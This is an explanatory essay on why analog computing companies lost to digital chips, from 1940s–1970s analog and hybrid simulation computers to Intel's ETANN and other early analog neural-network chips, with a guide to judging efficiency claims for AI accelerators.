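# Why analog computing companies have lost to digital chips, and whether AI changes the odds

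## What is analog computing, and what does it mean to beat a digital chip?

Analog computing uses continuous physical quantities, such as voltages, currents, charges or light, to represent numbers and calculate with them. A digital computer represents numbers as strings of bits, each 0 or 1. Dag Spicer, a curator at the Computer History Museum, told Communications of the ACM that analog computers had their heyday from about 1935 to 1980 and helped design jet aircraft, model the North American power grid and put people on the Moon. Digital machines then took over nearly all of that work. More recently, a group of companies has built analog chips for neural networks, the programs behind current AI, arguing that these programs suit analog hardware unusually well.

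Analog computing takes its name from the electrical model, or analogue, that an engineer wired up to represent the system under study. The engineer then measured how the model behaved. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) traces the word to this idea of computing by analogy. It also says that the line between continuous and discrete is blurred in practice, since most of the analog machines built were hybrids.

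### Adding 3 and 5

An analog circuit can add 3 and 5 by joining two wires. If one milliampere of current represents 1, a wire carrying 3 milliamperes and a wire carrying 5 meet at a junction, and 8 milliamperes flow out. The junction adds the currents because the total current into it must equal the total current out. Stony Brook University's *Electrical Components and Circuits* lists this rule, Kirchhoff's current law, among the basic properties of circuits.

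A digital circuit holds 3 as 011 and 5 as 101, and adds them column by column from the right, as on paper. In the right-hand column, 1 and 1 make 0 with 1 to carry. The other two columns each contain a single 1, which combines with the carried 1 to give the same result, so the answer is 1000, which is 8. Each column needs a small circuit called a full adder. *Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?* (Sun, Houshmand and Verhelst, 2024) counts five logic gates in a standard full adder, so this sum takes fifteen gates, each containing several transistors. The gap between digital and analog is wider for multiplication. According to Communications of the ACM, a digital multiplier takes hundreds of transistors, while an analog circuit can manage with a resistor and a junction.

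Analog computing is limited by its precision, which is how finely a device can distinguish one value from another. Engineers measure precision in bits. Four bits distinguish 16 levels, 8 bits distinguish 256, and each extra bit doubles the number. In the digital adder, one more bit requires one more full adder. On the wire, it requires either doubling the range of current or distinguishing currents half as far apart, against the same background noise. *Quantum computing using continuous-time evolution* (2020) calls this difference in encoding the main reason digital computers displaced analog ones so easily, though price and convenience mattered too. In *Analog Computing for the 21st Century* (2023), Ulmann says a typical analog computer resolves between one part in 1,000 and one part in 10,000, or roughly 10 to 13 bits. That is enough for a good deal of engineering, but higher precision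 requires more accurate manufacturing, whereas a digital designer can add bits.

### Analog does not mean special-purpose

People often confuse the distinction between analog and digital machines with the one between special-purpose and general-purpose machines. Analog and digital machines differ in how they represent numbers. Special-purpose machines serve one task or a narrow family of tasks, while users can reprogram general-purpose machines for new ones.

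All four combinations exist. The processor in a laptop is digital and general-purpose. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is digital and special-purpose, a chip for the dense matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Its energy advantage shrinks when a workload departs from the shapes its designers assumed, as Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) note in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*. The Telefunken RA800 was analog and general-purpose. In 1960 the German aerospace company Boelkow had three of them linked with some smaller machines to simulate a vertical-take-off jet, and by replugging the cables its engineers could have set up a different problem. A Second World War bomb sight was analog and special-purpose. The curator Alex Bochannek left such devices out of the Computer History Museum's analog gallery, which he limited to general-purpose machines, as Bochannek (2013) explains in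 *Why Analog Computers?*

Programming means different things on general-purpose digital and analog computers. To compute x = a(b + c), the digital processor in Ulmann's example runs six instructions in sequence: three to load the values, one to add, one to multiply and one to store the result. On an analog computer, the user connects a summing element to a multiplying element, and x appears as a voltage at the output. A larger problem takes more time on the digital machine and more components on the analog one, and if the analog machine has too few components, the problem does not fit. Users of digital differential analysers wired computing elements together as on an analog computer, but these machines are digital because they held their values in binary.

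An analog company may fail because its product is specialised rather than because it is analog, and a specialised digital product might have failed in the same market for the same reason. LISP machines, computers specialised for the programming language that early AI researchers favoured, were entirely digital, yet Bochannek lists them among the specialised machines that lost to cheaper and more flexible general-purpose computers.

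### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Any machine that competes with a digital chip also competes with that chip's successors, and for decades two regularities made the successors much better.

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 32-fold in a decade. Moore's law doesn't cover power, but Dennard scaling, which dates from 1974, does. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its operating voltage, by a factor of 1.4, its area halves, so twice as many fit in the same space. The energy of one switching event depends on capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by a factor of 1.4 cubed, to a little more than a third of what it was. The smaller transistor can also switch 1.4 times as often, so it uses about half as much power as before. The same area of chip can therefore hold twice as many transistors and run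 at a faster clock while giving off the same heat.

Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s, with the breakdown starting in 2005 according to *Communications of the ACM*. Clock speeds have stayed at a few gigahertz since then because power consumption now rises faster than clock speed. For example, going from 3 to 6 gigahertz typically more than doubles a chip's power consumption (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026, *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*).

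Digital chips kept improving after Dennard scaling ended. Moore's law continued, and designers found further gains in parallel processing and specialised circuits. Ulmann, who is affiliated with the analog computer maker anabrid, thinks digital machines are close to fundamental limits, but he grants that their energy efficiency rose several times over while clock speeds stayed flat. "Digital scaling" here means all of this improvement in density, speed, cost and energy use, whether it comes from smaller transistors or better design.

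### The arithmetic in a neural network

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, and adds up the products to get a new list. This operation is a matrix-vector multiplication. The layer then usually applies a simple function to each entry before passing the list on.

Here is the smallest interesting case. The inputs are 5 and 1. The weights form a 2-by-2 matrix whose top row is (2, 3) and whose bottom row is (1, 4). Each row produces one output:

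- top row: 2 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 13
- bottom row: 1 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 9

The unit of work is the multiply-accumulate (MAC), which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. The first output takes two MACs (the sum goes from 0 to 10, then to 13), and the whole layer takes four. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes a million. By convention, one MAC counts as two operations. Sun and colleagues point out that the most common layer types in deep networks all break down into sequences of matrix-vector multiplications, so a chip that does these well could be useful for many networks.

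Analog in-memory computing is the main attempt to build such a chip. It stores the weights in a memory array, multiplies them by the inputs there, and adds the products as current or charge, much as the currents in the two wires add at the junction. At the edges of the array, a digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns each input into an analog value, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns each sum back into bits.

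Training a network means adjusting its weights so that it learns, and inference means running the finished network. Developers train a network occasionally, but inference happens at every query. According to Ulmann and colleagues, inference at scale can account for more than 90% of total energy and cost, so they see it as the primary target for in-memory computing.

### When is a chip ten times better?

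Mythic, a company that makes analog processors for AI, told Communications of the ACM that its product matches the computing power of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the digital chip in greatest demand for AI, while using a tenth of the power. As reported, the claim doesn't specify the GPU, the precision, or the network, so a buyer can learn very little from it even if it is true. A lead, the ratio by which one device beats another, has a clear meaning only if we know the measure, the precision, the digital rival and its date, and how much of the system the measurement covers.

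The usual measure for AI hardware is TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second for each watt. Since a watt is a joule per second, 1 TOPS/W is a trillion operations per joule, or one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation. But buyers may care about more than energy, and the winner can change with the measure. Sun and colleagues compared models of analog in-memory computing and a digital version, which puts ordinary logic gates beside the memory cells. The digital arrays consistently did more work per second for each square millimetre of chip. They were also more energy-efficient up to 64 by 64 cells, but analog caught up and could pull ahead in larger arrays. Xu and colleagues add that performance per watt depends on how many inputs a chip processes together and how long they are, so comparisons should also account for the workload.

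Precision can change an efficiency figure by a factor of a hundred. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator*, simulated an analog design that reaches 1,023.2 TOPS/W with 1-bit inputs, 2-bit weights and 1-bit outputs, but 8.4 with 7-bit inputs, 4-bit weights and 7-bit outputs. The digital design in *SLICE-CiM* (2026) also varies, from 31.35 TOPS/W at 8 bits to 454.91 when its designers cut one of the two operands to 2 bits and lower the supply voltage. The same two designs can therefore show a 33-fold advantage for analog, if the best analog figure is compared with the 8-bit digital one, or a 54-fold advantage for digital, if the best digital figure is compared with the 7-bit analog one.

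Researchers try to correct for this by multiplying each figure by the bit widths involved. After this correction, Yang and colleagues' two results are close, at about 2,046 and 1,646. But the correction is a convention, and Yang's team cautions that different resolutions may carry different amounts of information.

The choice of digital chip for the comparison matters almost as much. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) reports that an analog circuit is 24.9 times as energy-efficient as a digital one, at 127.52 TOPS/W against 5.13. The two circuits have the same supply voltage and are both nominally 28-nanometre technology, but the analog circuit dates from 2024 and the digital one from 2018. One of the chips that Sun and colleagues used to check their model is a digital in-memory processor from 2022, also at 28 nanometres, with a published efficiency of 36.5 TOPS/W at 8 bits. The analog circuit would be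 about 3.5 times as efficient as that processor, so most of its apparent lead depends on which digital circuit it is compared with. The 3.5 figure is rough, because *IMC-CLINIC* derives its analog efficiency by dividing a 1-bit-equivalent result by 64, and operating conditions differ from chip to chip.

Efficiency figures also depend on how much of the chip is measured. Chip designers often report results for a macro, which is one memory array with its immediate circuits, apart from the rest of the chip. *Computing at the Edge Enabled by Indoor Photovoltaics and Ferroelectrics* (2026) warns that some published figures cover only the array and leave out its converters, which use a lot of power. The efficiency lost between macro and system varies too much for a standard discount to work, so the system itself has to be measured. *FlexSpIM* (2026) cites a macro that used 5.9 femtojoules per operation,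 or about 170 TOPS/W. Moving data in and out of it reduced efficiency by a factor of ten at system level, and by a further factor of two when the weights did not all fit on the chip. *A 33.6-136.2 TOPS/W Nonlinear Analog Computing-In-Memory Macro* (2025) describes an analog design, for a type of network that processes sequences such as speech, that kept most of its efficiency. Its macro achieved between 37 and 221 TOPS/W, and the system achieved 33.6 to 136.2.

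### What counts as losing

Surviving as a business is different from winning a fair comparison, and it is easier to check. An analog product or company has lost if the maker withdrew the product, failed, or moved to digital or other products. Bochannek writes that by the mid-1960s Electronic Associates (EAI), a large American maker of analog computers, was also offering fully digital systems. A company that completes such a move has lost as an analog company even if it prospers.

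An analog machine could lose in this sense without being slower. Ulmann holds that digital computers had basically replaced analog ones by the early 1980s, although they could not match their computational power for another one or two decades. He has a stake in the argument, and his claim presumably applies to the simulation problems at which analog computers were best. Analog computing could also lose without dying out. Bochannek notes that analog and hybrid computers kept a role in some fields, especially education, until late in the twentieth century.

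## Why did the electronic analog computer industry disappear?

Electronic analog computers solved differential equations, which describe how quantities change from moment to moment. Aircraft and missile makers were the main customers because they wanted to know how a design would move before they built it. Chris Bissell's *A great disappearing act* also lists nuclear engineering, process control and medicine as uses.

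### Solving an equation by wiring it

The key component was the operational amplifier, which multiplies a small voltage by a very large factor and reverses its sign. Robert Howe's *Analog Computers in Academia and Industry* (2005) gives a factor of about 50,000 for the amplifiers he and his colleagues used at the University of Michigan in 1947. On its own, such an amplifier is little use for arithmetic, because an input of 2 millivolts drives the output to 100 volts, roughly its limit. It becomes precise when an engineer connects the output back to the input through another component.

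If that component is a capacitor, the amplifier integrates, meaning that it keeps a running total of its input over time. The input voltage arrives through a resistor. The feedback holds the amplifier's own terminal within about 2 millivolts of zero, so nearly all of the input voltage lies across the resistor and drives a proportional current through it. The amplifier draws almost none of this current, so it flows into the capacitor and builds up charge there. The capacitor's voltage is the output, and for a resistance R and a capacitance C it follows the rule

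output = −(1/RC) × ∫ input dt

With R at 1 million ohms and C at 1 microfarad, RC is one second, and a steady input of 1 volt makes the output fall by 1 volt every second. If a resistor replaces the capacitor, the same amplifier adds its inputs or multiplies them by a constant, again with the sign reversed.

Now take a mass of 1 kilogram on a spring that pulls back with 4 newtons for every metre of stretch. By Newton's second law, its acceleration is −4 times its position. Let 1 volt stand for 1 centimetre of position, and likewise for 1 centimetre per second of velocity and 1 centimetre per second squared of acceleration. The operator needs three amplifiers:

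1. An integrator takes in the acceleration and puts out minus the velocity.
2. A second integrator takes in minus the velocity and puts out the position.
3. An amplifier whose feedback resistor is four times its input resistor turns the position into −4 times the position.

That last voltage is the acceleration, so a cord from the third amplifier to the first integrator closes the loop. The operator charges the second capacitor to 10 volts, which represents pulling the mass 10 centimetres to one side, and then starts the computation. The position voltage swings between +10 and −10 volts every 3.14 seconds, matching the motion of the mass. To add friction, the operator runs another cord from the first integrator's output, through an adjustable resistor, back to its input. Turning the resistor's knob changes the friction, and the effect appears at once on a screen or plotter. Bissell writes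 that users valued this "feel" for the engineering problem, and it was among the most common arguments for analog machines.

Analog operators also have to scale their problems, a chore that digital users with floating-point arithmetic avoid. In the example, if the mass starts 30 centimetres out, representing its acceleration takes 120 volts. That overloads the amplifier, so the operator has to rescale the problem. In a simulation with hundreds of amplifiers, every variable needs a scale that keeps its voltage below the limit but well above the noise.

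On larger machines, the operator did this wiring on a patch panel, a board of holes connected to the components' inputs and outputs. The operator joined the holes with cords, and could remove the board and store it with the problem still wired.

### One minute against 60 hours

A digital computer solves the same equation in steps. It calculates the acceleration from the current position, updates the velocity and position over a short interval, and repeats. A missile's motion is described by many linked equations, and each one adds work to every step, whereas an analog computer's amplifiers all run at the same time.

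The best-known comparison of analog and digital speed comes from Project Cyclone, which the US Navy began with the Reeves Instrument company in 1946. Its staff simulated a guided missile in three dimensions on an analog machine and used digital computers to check the results. Bissell, quoting the historian James Small, reports that an average analog run took about one minute and the digital check took 60 to 130 hours. The analog machine was therefore 3,600 to 7,800 times faster, and digital computers would have had to double their speed twelve or thirteen times to catch up.

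Only the digital machine gave an accurate answer, so the two machines were not doing quite the same job. Arthur Rubin wrote in his 1970 conference paper *Analog/hybrid* that early analog computers were accurate overall to about 5% on medium-sized nonlinear problems. The run times also leave out setup. Rubin recalls that an early machine without a patch panel could solve a complex set of equations in 5 milliseconds, but switching it to another problem took at least several days.

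If the rewiring took three days, the analog machine would have little advantage for a single missile run. It would need 72 hours of wiring and a minute of computing, while the digital machine would need 60 to 130 hours, ignoring the time to write its program. For a hundred runs with different settings, the analog machine would need about 74 hours and the digital one at least 6,000. Analog computers therefore suited organisations that studied the same system repeatedly, as most of the big customers did.

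### EAI and the hybrid computer

Rubin worked for EAI, which rose between 1955 and 1960 from a newcomer to the industry's major supplier. He attributes the rise to EAI's insistence on patch panels and a single console for setup and readout, which made its computers convenient to use, and to the arrival in the same period of components accurate to 0.01%. Boeing and Goodyear, which had built analog computers for their own industry, left the business, and Reeves followed in the early 1960s.

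WikiChip's *Electronic Associates, Inc. (EAI)* credits the company with over 70% of all precision general-purpose analog computers by the early 1960s. The figure probably comes from EAI itself, which made a similar claim in *analog computer*, the brochure for its flagship PACE 231R. The 231R cost between $20,000 and $1 million, according to WikiChip's *PACE 231R*. In the brochure, EAI admitted that programming took a major part of the computing cycle, and much of what it advertised was meant to shorten that work. The patch panel had 3,450 colour-coded holes. An optional unit read coefficients from punched tape and set 30 of them a minute, so it could set all 150 on a fully expanded machine in five minutes.

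In the 1960s Electronic Associates (EAI) and its rivals turned to hybrid computers, which link an analog machine to a digital one through converters. EAI's *HYDAC Simulation of a Terrain Avoidance Flight Control System* (1963) makes a good technical case for them. It describes the simulation of an aircraft that uses radar to fly low over rough ground. An analog computer solves the equations of motion well, but its circuits cannot practically store many miles of terrain. A digital computer can store the terrain, but EAI argued that the whole problem might exceed the speed and memory of all but the largest digital machines. A hybrid can solve the equations on its analog half and store the terrain on its digital half.

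Electronic Associates (EAI) marketed its computers to managers as well as engineers. Its *Desk top analog computers* promised that one engineer with a desktop machine could equal "several men limited to conventional design tools". A later brochure promised hybrid users an "unbeatable competitive edge". Ulmann (2006) points out in *Simulation by Hybrid Computer* that the brochure left out almost all technical features and compared hybrids with all-digital computing on cost and effectiveness.

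At least some customers agreed. When Lockheed replaced its hybrid equipment in 1966, EAI offered an inexpensive system and IBM proposed going all-digital, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Best of Both Worlds*. Lockheed chose a large Control Data digital computer, derived from a supercomputer, and four analog machines from Comcor, an EAI competitor. So a leading missile maker still wanted analog hardware twenty years after Cyclone began.

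### What an insider expected in 1970

Rubin's paper gives a worried insider's view of the business. The hardware had never been better. The largest consoles held 300 to 500 amplifiers, and nearly half of the larger consoles sold were going into hybrid systems. Digitally set coefficients in theory let users set up and check a problem in seconds. But Rubin thought the machines now had more speed than customers could use, and estimated that each hour of hybrid production could require two to five hours on a large digital computer just to analyse the output.

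The customers were a bigger problem. Aerospace and defence still bought most of the large systems, and the chemical industry's interest wasn't growing. Organisations tended to commit an analog computer full-time to one high-priority project, and when the project ended, nobody else had learned to use the machine. Engineers with small, short studies, which Rubin considered ideal for analog, used their employer's digital computer instead. Rubin says they chose it "simply because it was available", and denies that it was faster, cheaper, better or more accurate. As an EAI employee he had reason to say this, but he was also admitting that his company was losing the jobs it should have won most easily.

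Rubin also saw a contradiction in analog computers. Their great attraction was that an engineer could sit at one, turn knobs and think, but a fast, expensive machine was mostly idle while the engineer thought. Rubin wanted automatic patching, a high-level programming language and many graphics terminals sharing one hybrid computer, with a cheap digital computer controlling it all. If none of this happened, he expected analog to survive in teaching, in on-line experiments, on high-frequency problems too demanding for large digital machines, and among specialists "addicted to analog".

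Part of this already existed. Howe reports that a simulation centre founded at the University of Michigan in 1968 wired an analog computer's components to a matrix of digitally controlled switches. Users typed statements in standard mathematical terms, and up to five remote terminals could run each problem. But once a digital computer had to compile the equations, store the tables and serve the terminals, the analog computer did little except integrate.

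### The helicopter comparison of 1977

NASA's Ames Research Center needed to simulate helicopters in real time, with a pilot at the controls, and its digital computers were too slow. Bekey and Karplus (1977), in *Computers for Real Time Flight Simulation*, surveyed the alternatives, using as their benchmark a rotor with five blades, each divided into five segments. If the rotor turns 300 times a minute, a digital computer simulating it in steps of 10 degrees has about 5 milliseconds per step to do 1,341 multiplications or divisions, 735 additions and many table look-ups. A large general-purpose computer at another NASA centre took about 10 milliseconds per step, and machines of that class cost over $2 million.

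General-purpose hybrids did not make the shortlist. Bekey and Karplus granted that EAI and Applied Dynamics, the two leading American makers, had impressive products. But a fully expanded system cost well over $500,000, was awkward to program, and needed specialised maintenance. Automatic patching still couldn't handle all large problems. Bekey and Karplus ruled these machines out on price and convenience, without timing one on the rotor.

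The maintenance complaint is easy to believe. Rubin put the time between failures for a transistor amplifier at 30,000 to 60,000 hours, so a console with 400 of them would lose one about every 75 to 150 hours. One of the digital candidates, the AP-120B from Floating Point Systems, reportedly ran for 3,800 hours between failures.

The shortlist had four digital processors and one analog machine, SPURS, which Paragon Pacific had permanently wired for helicopters. Each of the five would work alongside an ordinary minicomputer, which the prices don't include.

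| Machine | Kind | Time per step (ms) | Price | State in early 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-120B | digital array processor | 3.5 | $80,000 | over 150 delivered |
| AD-10 | digital simulation processor | 0.60 | $85,000 | prototypes |
| HEP | digital, parallel | 0.46 | $750,000 | not yet working |
| G-471 | digital, parallel | 0.14 | $200,000 | on paper |
| SPURS | hard-wired analog | 5.0 | $120,000 | built for the US Army |

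The digital times were calculated from operation counts. They leave out the time spent communicating with the minicomputer, which Bekey and Karplus thought could take longer than the simulation. Even the AD-10 figure depended on an integration module that Applied Dynamics had designed but not built.

SPURS took 1 millisecond per blade however complicated the blade's equations were, an advantage that the table doesn't show. Bekey and Karplus estimated that adding three ways for the blades to bend would probably double or triple the digital times. The AP-120B would then need 7 to 10.5 milliseconds and miss the target, but the AD-10 would need 1.2 to 1.8 milliseconds and still be faster than SPURS. They called SPURS ideal for one specific helicopter problem, but a different kind of aircraft might need a different machine. They advised NASA to stop considering all analog and hybrid devices except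 SPURS, which it should keep only as a back-up.

The AP-120B is the most informative entry on the list, although it was the slowest of the digital machines. Its makers had designed it to process seismic and medical signals and had almost no experience of simulation. Bekey and Karplus called its suitability for the rotor problem a "happy accident". Customers in oil and medicine had already paid for its development, its reliability and by far the best software on the list, and a simulation laboratory could buy the machine for $80,000. EAI had no comparable market to help cover the cost of a large hybrid.

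### Two ways out of analog

Howe and three colleagues founded Applied Dynamics in 1957 to sell analog computers. Its AD-4 hybrid of 1966 sold more than 100 units over the following decade. In 1975 the company began developing the all-digital AD-10, at first as an accessory for hybrids. Hybrid users needed tables of measured data, such as a wing's lift at each angle and speed, which analog circuits handled badly. The AD-10 looked up the values and passed them to the analog side. Once Applied Dynamics added a digital integrator, customers no longer needed the analog side. Howe writes that the AD-10 went on to replace hybrids in major simulation laboratories around the world.

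The AD-10 still required users to scale their variables. Its 1985 successor, the AD-100, removed that requirement by using floating-point numbers, and Howe says it matched the speed of analog computers on complex systems. By the early to mid-1990s, single-chip microprocessors were approaching the AD-100's speed, so Applied Dynamics began building its systems from those chips, and later from PCs. Howe co-founded the company and may flatter its products, but the sequence of hardware changes is clear. Applied Dynamics survived as a simulation company, though not as an analog one, by keeping its customers and its knowledge of real-time simulation while replacing its hardware three times.

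These dates also help clarify Ulmann's claim that digital computers needed another decade or two after the early 1980s to match analog ones. According to Howe, a specialised digital machine matched them in 1985, and ordinary processors did so about ten years later.

EAI tried the same move. It set up a subsidiary to sell purely digital computers, according to the Computer History Museum's *Electronic Associates, Inc. (EAI)*. In the late 1980s, NASA funded EAI's work on a parallel digital computer whose design had evolved from analog machines. The principal investigator was George Hannauer, who had written about automatic patching for analog computers in 1969. But a separate company, EAI Simulation Associates, formed in 1994, brought the product to market. NASA's *Computer Technology* reports that the product could take over the analog processor's role in a hybrid simulation, replacing a pair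 of 17-foot racks that cost over $1.5 million with one cabinet at about a quarter of the cost.

By then EAI had left computing. In 1994 its only business was assembling circuit boards and other electronics for other manufacturers, according to Electronic Associates' *Form 10-K/A* (1995). It renamed itself EA Industries, lost money, and filed for bankruptcy on 21 May 1999, a few months after its main manufacturing subsidiary had done so (EA Industries' *Form 8-K* (1999) gives both dates). EAI had been the leading analog computer company, but the business that failed in 1999 was contract manufacturing.

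### No single cause

Bissell argues that no single cause explains the shift to digital, and is wary of accounts in which the better technology simply wins. The earlier shift from mechanical to electronic analog computers supports him. Small points out that the electronic machines were far less precise and could integrate only with respect to time, while a mechanical integrator could use any variable. They still displaced the mechanical ones because they were smaller, cheaper, faster and easier to move.

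Accuracy was probably a minor cause of the later shift too. Rubin remembers veteran users who saw no point in precise answers when their input data might be wrong by a factor of two. Repeatability mattered more. Managers trust new results when the machine also reproduces a familiar standard solution, and Rubin admits having sometimes "de-tuned" a machine until it gave the old answer. A digital program gives the same answer every time without such adjustments.

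Speed explains less of the early decline than one might expect. If Rubin is right, small jobs moved to digital computers in the 1960s even though analog machines were still faster at them. They moved because organisations already had a digital computer that could serve many departments. Bissell similarly notes that general-purpose digital machines had a wider market, especially in business. Speed mattered more for large real-time simulations, where analog remained in use longest. By 1977, specialised digital processors promised enough speed for these simulations at a fraction of the price of a hybrid computer.

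Simulation languages, which let engineers describe a system in equations or blocks, took away much of the industry's remaining business. The Computer History Museum credits them with ending the hybrid era. Some of this software copied the analog way of working. In Simulink, a widely used digital simulation package, engineers connect blocks on a screen much as their predecessors connected amplifiers on a patch panel. Bissell thinks this gives them some of the same feel for the problem.

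Analog and digital computers competed for about thirty years, and Bissell also rejects the usual account that analog computers flourished briefly and faded as soon as digital ones appeared. He says analog computers had mostly fallen out of use by the mid-1970s, but that may be too early, since EAI and Applied Dynamics were still selling hybrids in 1977 and some 231Rs ran into the early 1980s. The Anacom, an older kind of electrical analog computer, was still working at an engineering company in East Pittsburgh in 1991.

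## What happened to the analog neural-network chips of the 1980s and 1990s?

Analog computing got a second chance in the 1980s, after hybrid computers had lost most of their customers. Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), argued that engineers should model analog chips on nerve tissue. By 1990 Intel and several smaller companies were developing chips for neural networks, some analog and some digital. The analog chips were the first commercial test of whether neural networks suit analog hardware.

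### Mead's argument

Mead began *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990) with an estimate that the brain used a billionth as much energy per operation as a typical microprocessor. The microprocessor did about 10 million operations per second on 1 watt, so each operation took a tenth of a microjoule.

Switching one transistor took about a millionth of the energy of a digital operation. Mead traced the difference to two causes. Charging the wires raised the energy of each switching event about 100-fold, and a digital chip switched about 10,000 transistors to do one operation. Designers could reduce the wiring loss on a digital chip by keeping data close to where the chip used it. To avoid switching thousands of transistors per operation, they had to use the physics of the device to do the arithmetic. Wires could add currents and capacitors could integrate them, as in earlier analog computers.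 The current through a transistor can also rise exponentially with its control voltage, as the current through a nerve membrane does.

Mead's main example was a silicon retina, an image sensor that his colleague Mahowald had modelled on the eye. Each pixel's output is the difference between the light falling on it and the average light around it, which brings out edges. To get the average, Mahowald linked every pixel to its six neighbours through resistive elements. Current spreads through this network until the voltage at each point is a weighted average of the inputs, with the nearest pixels counting most. A digital chip would need a series of multiplications and additions to calculate that average for every pixel.

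The first version of the chip produced a random pattern under perfectly even light, because no two transistors are identical. Mead made a later version adapt by storing a small adjustable charge in each pixel. Ultraviolet light let that charge shift until the outputs evened out. Mead expected that larger systems would likewise correct for their own faulty parts as they learned.

Mead estimated that chips like these used 10,000 times less power than comparable digital systems. But the digital figure matches the one he gave for a general-purpose microprocessor, and he also reported that digital chips designed to keep data local had cut power by a factor of 10 to 100. The retina would have used 100 to 1,000 times less power than a digital chip of that kind.

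Mead's forecast that digital chips would become only another 100 times more efficient before transistors reached their physical limits was much too low. The 2022 digital in-memory processor that Sun and colleagues cite, at 36.5 TOPS/W, uses over three million times less energy per operation than Mead's microprocessor. The newer chip is specialised and its 8-bit operations are simpler, but these differences can't account for most of the gap.

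### Inside Intel's ETANN

In the winter of 1987–88, two Intel employees on a recruiting trip to Caltech discussed neural networks with Mead. One of them, Bruce McCormick, returned with ideas for testing neural networks with Intel's memory technology, according to the Computer History Museum. In 1989 Intel announced the 80170, or ETANN (Electrically Trainable Analog Neural Network).

ETANN stored each weight as charge on floating gates. A floating gate is a piece of conductor completely surrounded by insulator, so its charge stays for years. The charge changes how much current a transistor passes for a given input voltage, so the transistor can multiply the input by the stored value. Flash memory works on the same principle, and Mythic keeps its weights in flash cells.

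The chip's 10,240 weights formed two arrays of 5,120. Each array had 64 neurons, and each neuron received 64 input voltages and 16 fixed voltages. At each neuron, 80 multiplier circuits produced currents that added up on a shared wire, and an amplifier turned the sum into an output with an S-shaped response (Lindsey, Denby and colleagues, 1992, *Drift Chamber Tracking with a VLSI Neural Network*). The chip could then feed the 64 outputs into the second array and reuse the amplifiers, which gave it a two-layer network. Intel claimed 2 billion connections (multiply-accumulates) per second. At that rate, the chip took about 5 microseconds to use every weight once.

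ETANN could not train itself, so Intel sold a training system that ran from a PC. The user first trained a software simulation of the chip and loaded the resulting weights. The PC then sent example inputs to the real chip, measured its outputs, calculated how to change each weight to reduce the error, and made the changes with voltage pulses strong enough to force electrons through the insulation. This cycle repeated until the outputs were good enough. Training was slow because each weight update took hundreds of microseconds, according to WikiChip's *ETANN*, long enough to run the finished network dozens of times. Repeated rewriting also eventually degraded the memory cells.

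Training with the real chip in the loop put Mead's idea about adaptation into practice. If one multiplier consistently gave 10% too much, training would settle on a smaller weight for it. This works only for errors that stay the same, and some of ETANN's varied. Lindsey's team list four limits on its accuracy: a resolution of 6 to 7 bits for each weight, a maximum weight of 2.5, multiplication that was not quite linear, and electronic jitter. Training could partly compensate for the nonlinearity, but not for the jitter, which differed from one run to the next. Stored charge also drifted over the years. *Single Transistor Learning Synapses*, citing the chip's developers, gives a typical resolution of four bits after ten years.

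### How much faster was it?

Mead's typical microprocessor, from a paper submitted in February 1990, is a reasonable digital rival for a chip launched in 1989:

- One connection counts as two operations.
- At 10 million operations per second, the microprocessor handles 5 million connections per second.
- ETANN's 2 billion connections per second are 400 times as many.

ETANN's lead in energy was a little smaller. It drew 1.5 watts on average and used 0.75 nanojoules per connection, while the microprocessor used 200 nanojoules, about 270 times as much.

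The real lead may have been larger than 400, because that figure allows the microprocessor no time to fetch weights from memory and counts a multiplication as a single operation. According to The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip*, a high-end PC of 1989 had an 80386 processor running at up to 20 megahertz, which would have had to finish an operation every two clock cycles to match Mead's figure. But the chip's 2 billion connections per second assumes a network that uses every weight on the chip. The network that Lindsey's team ran had 12 inputs, 48 neurons in its first layer and 64 in its second. It used about 3,650 weights, not counting those for the fixed inputs, which reduces the lead to about 140. The microprocessor could also calculate far more precisely than 6 bits.

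A lead of 140 to 400 is still very large, but most of it had little to do with analog circuitry. Soon after the launch, Mark Holler, who led ETANN's development, compared nine neural chips in *VLSI Implementations of Learning and Memory Systems*. They included a digital chip from Adaptive Solutions, which made the CNAPS neurocomputer, and an AT&T chip that stored its weights digitally but summed the products as current.

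| Chip | Kind | Connections per second | Weights on chip | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel ETANN | analog | 2 billion | 10,240 | 6 bits |
| Adaptive Solutions | digital | 1.6 billion | about 262,000 at 8 bits | 1 to 16 bits, selectable |
| Hitachi (eight wafers) | digital | 2.3 billion | 73,700 | 6 bits |
| AT&T | hybrid | 80 billion | 8,000 to 32,000 | 1-bit inputs, 1- to 4-bit weights |

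ETANN was only 1.25 times as fast as the digital Adaptive Solutions chip, which held about 26 times as many weights, could learn without outside help, and let users choose the learning method. ETANN was already on sale for $940, while the Adaptive Solutions chip was not yet available and used slightly finer manufacturing technology. Even so, the comparison shows that a digital designer could get 80% of ETANN's speed by putting many simple multipliers on one chip.

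Computer Architecture Today, a blog for computer designers, reproduces a speed comparison of digital, analog and hybrid neural hardware from Heemskerk's 1995 survey. The blog reports that analog machines performed better but that their precision was a concern. Holler's table suggests the same trade-off. AT&T's hybrid was 40 times as fast as ETANN, but it accepted only black-and-white inputs because its designers built it to read handwritten characters.

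### Too fast and too small

Holler thought most of these chips had the wrong balance of speed and memory. ETANN could use each of its weights 195,000 times a second. Holler estimated that tasks people do in about a second, such as speech or vision, would need only around 100 uses a second, which is about how often nerve cells fire. Holler also argued that low-precision parts can't support chains of calculation much longer than 100 steps. If each step is accurate to 1%, the errors could add up to 100% after 100 steps.

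By this estimate, a speech system built around ETANN would leave the chip idle more than 99.9% of the time. The system would also have far too few weights. Holler wanted 10 million weights for progress on speech and vision, which would take 977 ETANNs costing about $920,000, while Intel's own board held eight. A digital chip with spare time can load the weights for another part of the network and run that part too, but ETANN's weights took too long to rewrite, and rewriting wore out its cells.

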